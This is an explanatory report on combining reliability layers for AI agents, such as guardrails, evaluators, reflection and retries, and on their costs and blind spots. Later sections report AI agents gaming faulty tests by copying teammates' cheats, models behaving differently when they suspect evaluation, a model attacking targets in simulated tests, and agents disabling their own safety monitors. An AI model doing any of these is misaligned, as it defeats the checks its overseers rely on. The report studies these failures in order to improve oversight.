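DunCrew never ran with Governor but without Reflexion, so Deng's data can't show how the two interact. Deng acknowledges that the study wasn't randomised and recommends a trial that runs both versions at the same time.

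### Two pairs of layers with all four conditions

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unequal tasks by continuing each run twice from the same state, once with their system's help and once without. They did this at 200 moments when the system was about to help an agent. The run with help scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied.

Sentry makes two kinds of repair. It first checks whether the agent's next action fits the format that the environment requires. If it doesn't, the agent has to propose another, as in block-and-revise. If the action is valid, a model reads the last five steps and looks for loops, stalled work or unsupported reasoning. When it finds a problem, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from similar failures, and the agent reconsiders its next step. This second repair combines an evaluator with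 reflection. After ten more steps, the model judges whether the agent has recovered, and Sentry stores a new lesson only if the agent has.

Ji and colleagues also combined Sentry with ACE, an existing method that turns experience from past tasks into a playbook of advice. ACE keeps the playbook in the agent's prompt, so it works like reflection carried over from one task to the next.

Their results include all four conditions for two pairs of layers, but they don't calculate the interactions. The table calculates them for three tests: WebShop, a simulated online shop; AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps; and Mind2Web Replay, which uses recorded websites. Scores are out of 100. The "expected" column gives the score both layers would reach together if each closed the same share of the gap to 100 with or without the other.

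| Layers and test | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check and guided repair, WebShop | 17.0 | 27.2 | 29.7 | 46.8 | +6.9 | 38.3 |
| Format check and guided repair, AppWorld | 25.6 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 38.5 | +6.1 | 32.4 |
| ACE and Sentry, WebShop | 18.6 | 33.5 | 49.5 | 55.5 | −8.9 | 58.7 |
| ACE and Sentry, Mind2Web Replay | 42.1 | 56.2 | 72.9 | 78.9 | −8.1 | 79.5 |

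The format check and guided repair helped more together than their separate gains would suggest. On AppWorld, the format check added only 1.3 points alone but 7.3 when guided repair was already in place. This is probably because an agent can both get stuck in a loop and write invalid commands during one long task, and fixing only one problem can still leave it to fail. For example, an agent that stops repeating the same search still fails if it can't write a valid purchase command. Sentry also learns from its recoveries, so when one repair helps an agent get further, the other repair has more lessons to use.

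This calculation assumes that Sentry with both repairs switched off would perform like the agent alone. Ji and colleagues used 100 tasks for each test and ran every version five times. The standard deviation between runs was less than two points for both the full system and the agent alone, so run-to-run variation alone probably doesn't explain interactions of this size. The interactions could still change with a different set of tasks.

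Combining ACE and Sentry gave the best result on both tests. Their combined gain was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, which is expected even without interference because each leaves fewer errors for the other to fix. On Mind2Web Replay, ACE closed 24% of the gap to a perfect score when used alone and 22% of the remaining gap when added to Sentry, close to what independence predicts. On WebShop, the figure fell from 18% to 12%, which suggests some overlap. Sentry is the better first choice for a builder, since it gained about twice as much as ACE on each test.

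Ji and colleagues removed six parts of Sentry, one at a time. On WebShop, the losses ranged from 12.5 to 33.2 points and added up to about 115, although the full system gained only 29.8 points over the bare agent. These losses shouldn't be read as separate contributions, because the parts depend on each other. Matching lessons to failures, for example, has no value without lessons to match. Removing the check on whether the agent needed help caused the largest loss. The score fell to 13.6, below the 17.0 that the agent reached with no help, so without this check the other parts made the agent worse on this test.

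Layers can also interfere with each other through the prompt. When Ji and colleagues kept all of Sentry's lessons in the agent's prompt, as well as retrieving relevant ones after a failure, the WebShop score fell from 36.4 to 29.6. Deleting the lessons about failures from ACE's playbook raised its score from 33.5 to 39.1. In one run, three such lessons kept the agent comparing products after it had found a suitable one, so it never bought anything. If the refund shop adds reminders, policy warnings and past lessons to one prompt, it should test them together, because advice that helps in one case can mislead the agent in another.

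All the results in the table come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that acted as the agent, failure detector and recovery judge. Human annotators agreed with 86.0% of its decisions about when to step in and 81.8% of its judgements about recovery. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B in every role, Sentry still beat the other run-time methods. But a stronger agent that rarely writes invalid actions would benefit less from the format check, so the interaction would be smaller.

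### Components tested separately

Developers can already combine many more layers than anyone has tested together. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes ten IBM components that developers can add to an agent alone or in combination. They include a guardrail that checks tool calls before they run and a reviewer that catches tool results that look successful but contain an error message.

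Wright and colleagues evaluated each component separately. The guardrail raised GPT-4o's average results on the airline tasks of *τ-bench* only slightly, but improved repeated success more. The reviewer nearly doubled one measure of success on database queries. These results don't show whether the guardrail would leave the reviewer fewer errors to find, or whether two sets of feedback would confuse the agent.

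Testing every combination of ten components, with each one either on or off, would take 1,024 conditions. A carefully chosen set of 128 would be enough to estimate every separate gain and every pairwise interaction if interactions among three or more components are negligible. That is still a large experiment, so a builder would do better to start with the two or three layers most likely to help.

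Reflection can also be trained into the model. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to recover from tool failures and users' corrections. They had nine models attempt tasks while tools returned realistic errors, then compared successful and failed attempts to extract rules for recovery. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of recovery, then trained it further with reinforcement learning in which some tools still failed. The trained model averaged 58.6 across five tests of tool use.

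Removing one of these training stages would show how much it contributes to the finished model. It wouldn't show how trained reflection combines with a guardrail or an evaluator, because Dong and colleagues changed the model and not the layers around it. The "no layers" condition already includes some reflection for a model like this and for reasoning models that check their own drafts, so an interaction measured on an older model may not apply to them.

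### Withholding errors or correcting them

A combined system can look more accurate without producing more correct work. *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a November 2026 InfoQ article, describes a benchmark of six reliability layers. In this test, voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and didn't recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial extraction limited how many correct records the pipeline could deliver.

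Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records and gets 800 right. Filters can only withhold records, so even perfect ones would deliver just those 800. An extractor that got 850 right would deliver more correct records than any number of extra filters could, so InfoQ recommends measuring the yield of correct records and fixing the extraction step before adding more checks.

Sentry's layers did more than filter because the agent could take another action and see the result, whereas a model that corrects its own extracted record gets no new evidence just by doing so.

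InfoQ also recommends replacing generation with a deterministic lookup where possible. The refund agent's harness can copy the $144 the customer paid directly from the order record. The model then can't write $180 by mistake, and the three layers don't need to check the amount.

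## What do extra layers cost, and when is a simpler agent better?

Copying $144 from the order record costs almost nothing, but most layers use resources that the builder has to pay for. These resources are measured in different units, so the shop has to convert them to money before it can compare two designs.

| Cost | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | tokens or dollars per task | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens with a planner and verifier at every step; 1.00 to 1.25 times the cost with one review of finished code |
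| Delay | seconds per task | 13.8 seconds per answer in the layered medical system |
| False alarms | correct results rejected | 45 per 1,000 requests for the refund evaluator |
| Human review | staff hours | about 21 hours per 1,000 requests, if each of the 125 withheld decisions takes ten minutes |
| New faults | tasks the system fails only after the change | a new reminder crowds an important fact out of the prompt |

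False alarms can make a check harmful even if running it is free. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's recorded attempts at 492 software problems. With one attempt per problem, submitting every attempt solved 32.5% of them. Submitting only those that a model judge scored above a fixed threshold solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. The judge also held back broken fixes, but this measure doesn't count that benefit. Iyengar's planning method came within 0.4 points of the best possible choice. It used no judge when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more.

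Changes to an agent can introduce faults that automated checks miss. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, on the same 50 tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every code change that the researchers traced a drop in quality to had passed all of the project's automated checks. Changes to the parts that communicate with the model or manage its context were the most likely to precede worse results, while changes to security parts were mostly harmless. Adding a guardrail outside the prompt may therefore be safer than adding more text to the prompt. But these releases changed many things besides checks, and 50 tasks may be too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

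Catching such faults means running the whole agent again after each change. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in API fees. The five harness projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so testing every release this way would cost a project about $62,000 to $750,000 a year.

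### Giving the simple agent the same budget

As with reflection, a fair test of any layered agent lets the simple agent spend the same budget on retries or a stronger model.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran this test on HumanEval's 164 problems. They re-evaluated three complex designs and compared them with three simple strategies. The complex designs were *Reflexion*; LDB, which follows a program's execution step by step to find bugs; and LATS, which searches a tree of alternative solutions. Of the simple strategies, "retry" calls the model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature to make later attempts more varied. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

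| Agent (GPT-4 unless stated) | Accuracy | Cost for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation, starting with Llama-3 8B | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| *Reflexion* | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB matched warming's accuracy but cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. A cheaper version of LDB, with GPT-3.5 doing the debugging, reached 91.0% for $2.19, but using warming on half the problems and a single attempt on the rest could give about the same result. None of the papers that introduced the complex agents compared them with these simple strategies, so they couldn't show that reflection or search produced the gains.

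The simple agents still had one layer, since they used the example tests to decide when to try again. The experiment is therefore evidence for using a deterministic check with retries, and against spending more on reflection when such a check exists. The refund agent has no example tests, so retries would help only if it could detect a bad draft some other way. HumanEval was also fairly easy for GPT-4, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection might help more on harder programming tasks.

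Much of the same team extended cost-controlled testing to nine models and nine benchmarks the following year. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000. Setting a model to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Two web agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. (They also used different models, so the harness wasn't responsible for the whole difference.)

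However, simpler agents did not always do better. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark outperformed a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, although the general-purpose one was usually cheaper. Agents that used tools to check their results, for example by writing tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't show that checking caused the success, because easier tasks may also be easier to check.

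### When retries can't catch up

If an agent retries until a check accepts its result, its accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted results that are right, even with unlimited attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write programs until one passed HumanEval's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were right. For several weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

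Suppose the shop uses its refund evaluator to check the decisions of a cheap model that has a 60% chance of being right on every request. With the evaluator's usual error rates, 87.7% of accepted decisions are right, however often the model retries. A model that is right 90% of the time does better in one attempt with no evaluator.

Further attempts can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as +1, an accepted wrong program as −4 and no answer as zero. Even when they treated computation as free, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test. Programs for easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for accepting a wrong program is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero. The researchers did not estimate how large that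 penalty would be in any real deployment.

Iyengar found that, on the same problems, only 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The two findings are consistent because the studies measure different shares. A strong model makes fewer errors, but they are harder to catch. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and right programs always passed, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong one's. The stronger model is still the better choice, but the shop can't assume that its evaluator will miss the same share of a new model's errors.

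Checking also uses up budget that could go to further attempts. For a fixed number of attempts at GPQA questions, a majority vote of nine judge calls beat a single call by 1.2 to 4.8 points. But when Iyengar counted each judge call as another attempt against the budget, always making nine calls did 3.8 points worse than the best split between attempts and judge calls. On MATH-500, the extra calls made almost no difference even for a fixed number of attempts.

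### How much harness does a strong agent need?

Stronger models might also make parts of the harness unnecessary. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested this in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, using machine-learning engineering tasks from MLE-bench. In this benchmark, agents enter past data-science competitions and can earn medals based on how human competitors scored. The researchers mainly used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and changed one part of the harness at a time.

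- **Tools.** In one version, the model could only write a script for the harness to run. In the other, it could read files and run commands itself. This produced the largest gain in the study.
- **Search.** The harness ran a series of sessions and used one of four rules to choose which earlier solution, if any, the next session should build on. With 24 hours for each rule, none did significantly better than another.
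- **Autonomy.** A single 24-hour session, in which the model decided what to try next, won significantly more medals than any of the four search rules.
- **More agents.** On 14 harder tasks, the single session won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when it could delegate work to helpers, 52.4% with three independent copies, and 33.3% when the copies could also send each other messages.

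The copies that exchanged messages produced a medal-winning entry 53.0% of the time, but often submitted a different one because it scored better on their own validation data. Much of their loss therefore came from evaluating finished work poorly.

The researchers then compared the single session with four published harnesses on 30 tasks, with equal time and hardware. With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 47.1% for the best published harness. No published harness was significantly better than the single session with any of the strong models tested, including Kimi K3. A published harness had a higher average only with Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

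The simplest design, a single session, cost an estimated $12.12 in tokens per run, compared with $1.95 for a harness called AiScientist, because the session resends its growing history at every turn. Renting the hardware for 24 hours costs another $24 to $85, so the single session was about 12% to 39% more expensive overall.

To explain these measured results, Brilliantov and colleagues conjecture that training models to work as coding agents has replaced much of what harness designers used to supply by hand. The exception for Gemma fits this idea, as do the records of the single sessions, in which the model tried a range of techniques early and later concentrated on improving its score, without instructions from a harness. But the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without this training, so greater general ability could explain the pattern equally well.

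Training a model on a harness's output doesn't always make it as accurate as the harness. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B in a harness that made 85 calls per maths problem, combining separate solutions into new ones, and it reached 43.6% accuracy. They then trained the same model on records of those runs to solve problems in one pass, and accuracy levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in the same way closed the gap. In simpler tasks, a larger model, a longer chain of reasoning or a simpler harness also helped.

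Gai and colleagues also prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a model of fixed depth with only a short chain of reasoning can't reproduce some searches that a harness can run by calling the model repeatedly. Current agents reason at length and use tools, so the proof doesn't rule out that they have learned such searches in training.

Brilliantov and colleagues tested only search methods and teams of agents, so their results are not evidence against guardrails such as the shop's $500 rule.

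### Controls that save money

A control can offset its own overhead by preventing wasted work. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* with an agent that operates on-screen interfaces. A supervisor in the harness handles every action. When a tool result supports a specific next step, a rule called binding makes the agent take that step even if the model proposes a different one. The supervisor also limits how often the agent can try to recover from a failure. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on 225 episodes with all controls on, and on another 225 with each change below.

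| Change | Successes | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all controls on) | 185 | 112 s | 41,800 |
| Actions can bypass the supervisor | 164 | 124 s | 48,100 |
| No fail-safe defaults | 169 | 158 s | 60,600 |
| No binding | 161 | 129 s | 49,300 |
| Binding and automatic submission relaxed | 154 | 120 s | 46,800 |
| No limit on recovery | 188 | 417 s | 101,400 |

Removing any control except the recovery limit made the agent succeed less often and use more time and tokens. Without binding, for example, it succeeded 24 fewer times and used 18% more tokens. These controls were therefore worth having even for a builder who cared only about saving time and tokens.

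Removing the recovery limit led to three more successes, a difference that could easily be chance, but took 3.7 times as long and used 2.4 times as many tokens. Across the 225 episodes, each extra success took about 6.4 hours of running time and 4.5 million tokens, compared with a little over two minutes and 51,000 tokens for the average success with the limit in place.

Unlimited recovery is rarely worthwhile, because the agent fixes the easy failures early and spends the remaining time on those it can't fix. The stuck episodes in *The Verifier Tax*, where all three of the verifier's rejections had the same reason, fit this pattern. The results from Song and colleagues cover one model and one family of tasks, so another agent may need a different limit.

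### When another check stops paying

The refund shop can decide how many evaluators to use by putting a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose that:

- a wrong decision that goes out costs $40 more than one that an evaluator catches
- a false alarm costs $6, for ten minutes of staff time at $36 an hour
- each evaluator call costs 5 cents.

Another evaluator pays for itself only if

new errors caught × $40 > new false alarms × $6 + decisions checked × $0.05

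The agent and evaluators have the same error rates as in the earlier refund examples. The evaluators run in sequence. Their misses have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, as do their false alarms, and both follow the same type of distribution as in Han's model. Costs are per 1,000 requests, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Evaluators | Wrong decisions released | Right decisions withheld | Cost of errors | Cost of false alarms | Cost of checks | Total |
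|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 | $800 | $270 | $50 | $1,120 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 75 | $352 | $450 | $94 | $895 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 97 | $200 | $583 | $135 | $919 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 115 | $130 | $688 | $176 | $994 |

The first evaluator saves $2,880 and the second saves $225. The third catches fewer than four more errors, worth about $152, but its 22 additional false alarms and 834 additional calls cost $175, so the shop should stop at two evaluators.

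The number of evaluators worth running depends much more on the cost of an error than on the price of a check. A second evaluator is worth adding if a released error costs more than about $20, a third above $46 and a fourth above $83. Even if the calls were free, the threshold for the fourth would fall only to about $60, because most of its cost comes from false alarms. For an action that could lose $50,000, many more checks would be worth running, though a permission rule might give the same protection for less.

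The shop should also compare adding a second evaluator with switching to a stronger model. Suppose the stronger model makes half as many errors and the shop keeps only one evaluator. If that evaluator still misses 20% of errors, the total falls to $735 before the model's extra cost, so switching is cheaper than adding an evaluator if the model adds less than 16 cents per request. But if the stronger model's errors are subtler and the evaluator misses 30% of them, the total is $935, and two evaluators on the old model would be cheaper even if the stronger model cost nothing extra.

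## When do passed checks give false assurance?

The refund shop could put a price on each evaluator because it knew how many bad decisions the evaluator missed. Builders often underestimate that number, so they release more errors than they expect and may drop other safeguards they still need.

### Correct but incomplete

Yajie Yin describes one cause, the "completeness blind spot", in *Grading the Graders* (2026). A check can confirm that every answer an agent proposed is right without establishing that the agent proposed every right answer. If C is the set of proposed answers and P is the required property, these are separate claims:

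- Correctness: every answer in C satisfies P.
- Completeness: every answer that satisfies P is in C.

In Yin's algebra example, an agent had to find every value of a that met a condition. The right answer was 0 and 2, but the agent proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It could not detect the missing 0 because it tested only the values it received. A checker that solves the equation itself and compares all the solutions with the agent's answer rejects it.

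The refund shop could make this mistake during a product recall. Suppose it asks the agent to refund everyone who bought a jacket from a faulty batch. The agent proposes 212 refunds, and the evaluator correctly approves each one. If 230 customers bought the jacket, 18 get nothing even though every check passed. To find those customers, the shop has to query its database for all orders from that batch and compare them with the agent's list.

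A guardrail that only examines proposed tool calls has nothing to check when an agent skips a required one. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Skipping a required tool call was the most common failure for every model, accounting for 36% to 57% of failures.

Yin classifies checks by what their verdict rests on and what a pass establishes.

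| Level | Basis of the verdict | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own statement | Nothing guaranteed |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | A known answer or other independent evidence | The proposed answers are right |
| L3 | A solver or formal rule for one property | Nothing is missing for that property, within stated limits |
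| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing within that domain |
| L5 | A universal check | Impossible |

The levels describe guarantees, not accuracy, so an L2 check can make fewer mistakes than an L3 check. Builders also can't always move up a level. For example, code can list every order from a faulty batch, but it can't list every fact that might be relevant to a medical diagnosis.

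A check can still report that it lacks the information to support an answer. In a test on fictional medical cases, Yin used the Alvarado score, which rates suspected appendicitis from eight items such as symptoms and blood results. When items were missing, the program calculated the range of possible scores. One patient could have scored from 3 to 8, so the program did not support the model's confident diagnosis. Another could have scored from 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing value was.

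A reliable checker can also be given the wrong thing to verify, so testing it by itself is not enough. Yin's maths checker got all 42 of its own test cases right. In the full system, a model split each problem into parts and specified what the checker should verify. Sometimes the checker verified a wrong subproblem or never received the final answer. The full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, and Yin attributes the variation in accuracy mainly to how the model split the problems. The model alone solved all 20 each time, so checking could not have raised the score.

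Some checks pass everything because they aren't running. In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source product from Nvidia, Yin turned on a fact-checking setting without enabling the check it controls. The software gave no error, and contradictory facts got through in all 30 runs. Builders can detect an inactive check by regularly sending a known bad case through the live system. They should also record "not checked" separately from "passed".

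### When the judge is related to the author

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from another source. Measuring it requires an outside standard of quality. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of its own model's decisions and 80% of another model's. If staff find that 90% of the first model's decisions and 80% of the second's are right, the evaluator may have no bias. If they find that 80% of each model's decisions are right, the evaluator is favouring its own model's work.

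Hiding the author's name from a judge removes only the bias that depends on the name. The judge may still approve mistakes it would have made itself, the same problem seen earlier with models that agree on wrong answers.

Yin argues that an answer from another language model is external but not independent, because the same cause may produce both models' errors. On this view, using another model as a judge guarantees nothing. Yin doesn't measure how often related judges fail, and a judge can be useful without a guarantee. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review code that included forbidden shortcuts written by the same model. It approved only 1 of the 172 shortcuts. The rule was explicit and the violations were visible in the code, so this was easier than finding a subtle error of judgement.

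In Yin's test of NeMo Guardrails, the guard model came from the same family as the model it protected. Its input check blocked every attack, but its output check blocked none. Each test used 30 runs and a limited set of attacks, so the results can't show whether an unrelated guard would have done better.

Agreement between model judges can also give false assurance. Yin asked language models to classify about 50 verification methods and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.84 among four model raters, but only 0.43 to 0.55 between a model rater and Yin. The models' agreement with each other can't show whether they or Yin were right. A builder should instead compare the judge with people on a sample of real cases, and report its errors separately for each model it judges.

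### When the guard also grades

In the medical system described earlier, the evaluators that filtered the answers also scored them, so any error they missed counted as a success. *Guardian Agent Bench* has a milder version of this problem.

| Role | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Writing scenarios and reference solutions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Approving scenarios | Fixed code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at least two people |
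| Acting as the agent | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Running all three guardrails | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Judging the results | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the reference solution |

The guardrails check a proposed tool call's arguments and relevance, and whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool. Under block-and-revise, the agent gets up to two retries before the harness permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

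With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of 429 runs that had succeeded without them. Overall success rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. Chance variation between runs probably explains little of this gain, because it should also have turned more than two earlier successes into failures.

Using Sonnet for both the guardrails and the judge could have inflated the gain, because an error it doesn't detect can pass both. Sonnet also wrote the reference solutions, so its guardrails may steer agents towards the kind of workflow it tends to produce, which the judge then scores highly.

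However, unlike the guardrails, the judge compared each run with a human-approved reference list of the required tools, arguments and order. Naik and colleagues also excluded scenarios with several equally good solutions. The judge's verdicts are therefore more trustworthy than those of a system that approves its own answers.

The judge agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases (93%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). At that rate, it would be wrong on about 39 of the 580 runs, more than the net gain of 28. Errors that affect runs with and without guardrails equally would largely cancel out, but Naik and colleagues would need to report human agreement separately for the two conditions to confirm that this happened.

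The same applies to comparisons between agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 74.8, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 73.8. A slight preference for a related model could produce a one-point lead, though the results don't show that it did.

The best remedy is to score the system with evidence that none of its guardrails use. For example, staff could review a random sample of refund decisions, including those that passed every guardrail, without seeing the guardrail results.

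### Too few clean tests

Suppose an agent passes n independent tests with no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

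When the shop measures an evaluator's miss rate, the sample size n is the number of bad decisions in the test. If the evaluator correctly judges the decisions on 1,000 requests, and 100 of those decisions were bad, its true miss rate could still be 3%.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that very rare failures can cluster on certain inputs. They turned school maths problems into templates, varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models. They counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong.

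In three examples, a single input value appeared in 81% to 86% of a model's failures. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, repeatedly failed when 2/7 of the golf balls in a problem were blue, calculating 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Voting removed scattered errors but left the ones the model made consistently.

When failures cluster like this, a good average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1% of requests, and 80% of those failures involve final-sale items, which make up 1% of requests. The agent then fails on 8% of final-sale requests. A random test of 1,000 requests would include about ten final-sale requests and would have a 37% chance of finding no failures of any kind.

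Kim, Gu and colleagues used these clusters to estimate failure rates with fewer tests, by a technique called the cross-entropy method:

1. Test inputs chosen at random from the whole range.
2. Find the values that appear in the failures, and choose inputs with those values more often.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, and mix in some tests from the whole range.
4. Correct for the extra attention to failures when calculating the overall rate.

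The corrected estimate from N tests is

(1/N) Σ f(x) P(x)/Q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if input x fails and 0 otherwise, P(x) is how often x occurs in the original distribution, and Q(x) is how often the method chose x. If final-sale requests make up 1% of normal requests and 50% of the tests, each failed final-sale test counts as 0.02 of a failure.

On one template, the method reached the same precision as random testing with 156 times fewer runs. On the others, the reduction ranged from none to about 17 times. The method works best when failures are rare but concentrated. It needs at least one failure to learn from and samples at random until it finds one. Even after a million runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.00053% at 99% confidence.

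The shop could apply the method by generating test orders with different discounts, sale terms and delivery dates, if fixed code can calculate the right refund for each. Nobody has yet shown that failures cluster as strongly when a frontier agent works through many steps.

Tests also need to repeat the same request. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar safety results over one to three samples could differ substantially over many. In a calibration run, 5.5% of responses failed even at temperature zero. A prompt that fails at that rate would pass three tests in a row 84% of the time. The models that Broadwater compared were small or, like GPT-4o, old.

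### Agents that respond to checks

A check can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Vaid studied this with programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

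In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent had | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
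| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The fifth row comes from the AI reviewer described above. This reviewer was almost perfect when judged by its own verdicts, but 59 of the 172 agents that could read its decisions still cheated.

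Vaid's abstract describes rejection as "little protection". "Partial protection" seems more accurate, because far more agents copied the cheat when it was labelled accepted. But the rejected entry still contained working code that passed the visible test, and 34% is about five times the rate for agents working alone.

Describing the check to agents was also risky. When agents working alone were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The comparison is imperfect because only one group worked in teams.

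These effects varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting each task in a new context may limit the spread.

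Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work, and making sure warnings from honest agents arrive before then too. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid didn't test this. The refund shop could store the reason for each refusal and leave out the rejected method. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be very different for refunds.

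Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that this suspicion appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Claude Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed behaviour, cheema argues, so readers can't tell how far to discount a clean result. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening.

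Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model reasons that nobody is at risk. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked targets in simulated tests, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence. Builders can get stronger evidence by using test requests that look like ordinary work and comparing the results with a sample of live cases.

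An agent with enough access can also interfere with the check itself. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had weakened or disabled safety monitoring during coding work. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Whatever the reason, a monitor should run where the agent has no permission to change it, and work should stop if the monitor doesn't report.

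### When an imperfect check still helps

An imperfect check can still be useful despite these problems. Even if the judge in *Guardian Agent Bench* was somewhat lenient, the guardrails probably repaired a useful share of failures while blocking very little good work. In Yin's medical test, a simple rule about missing information caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. The rule raised no false alarms, but the test was small and Yin had calibrated the rule.

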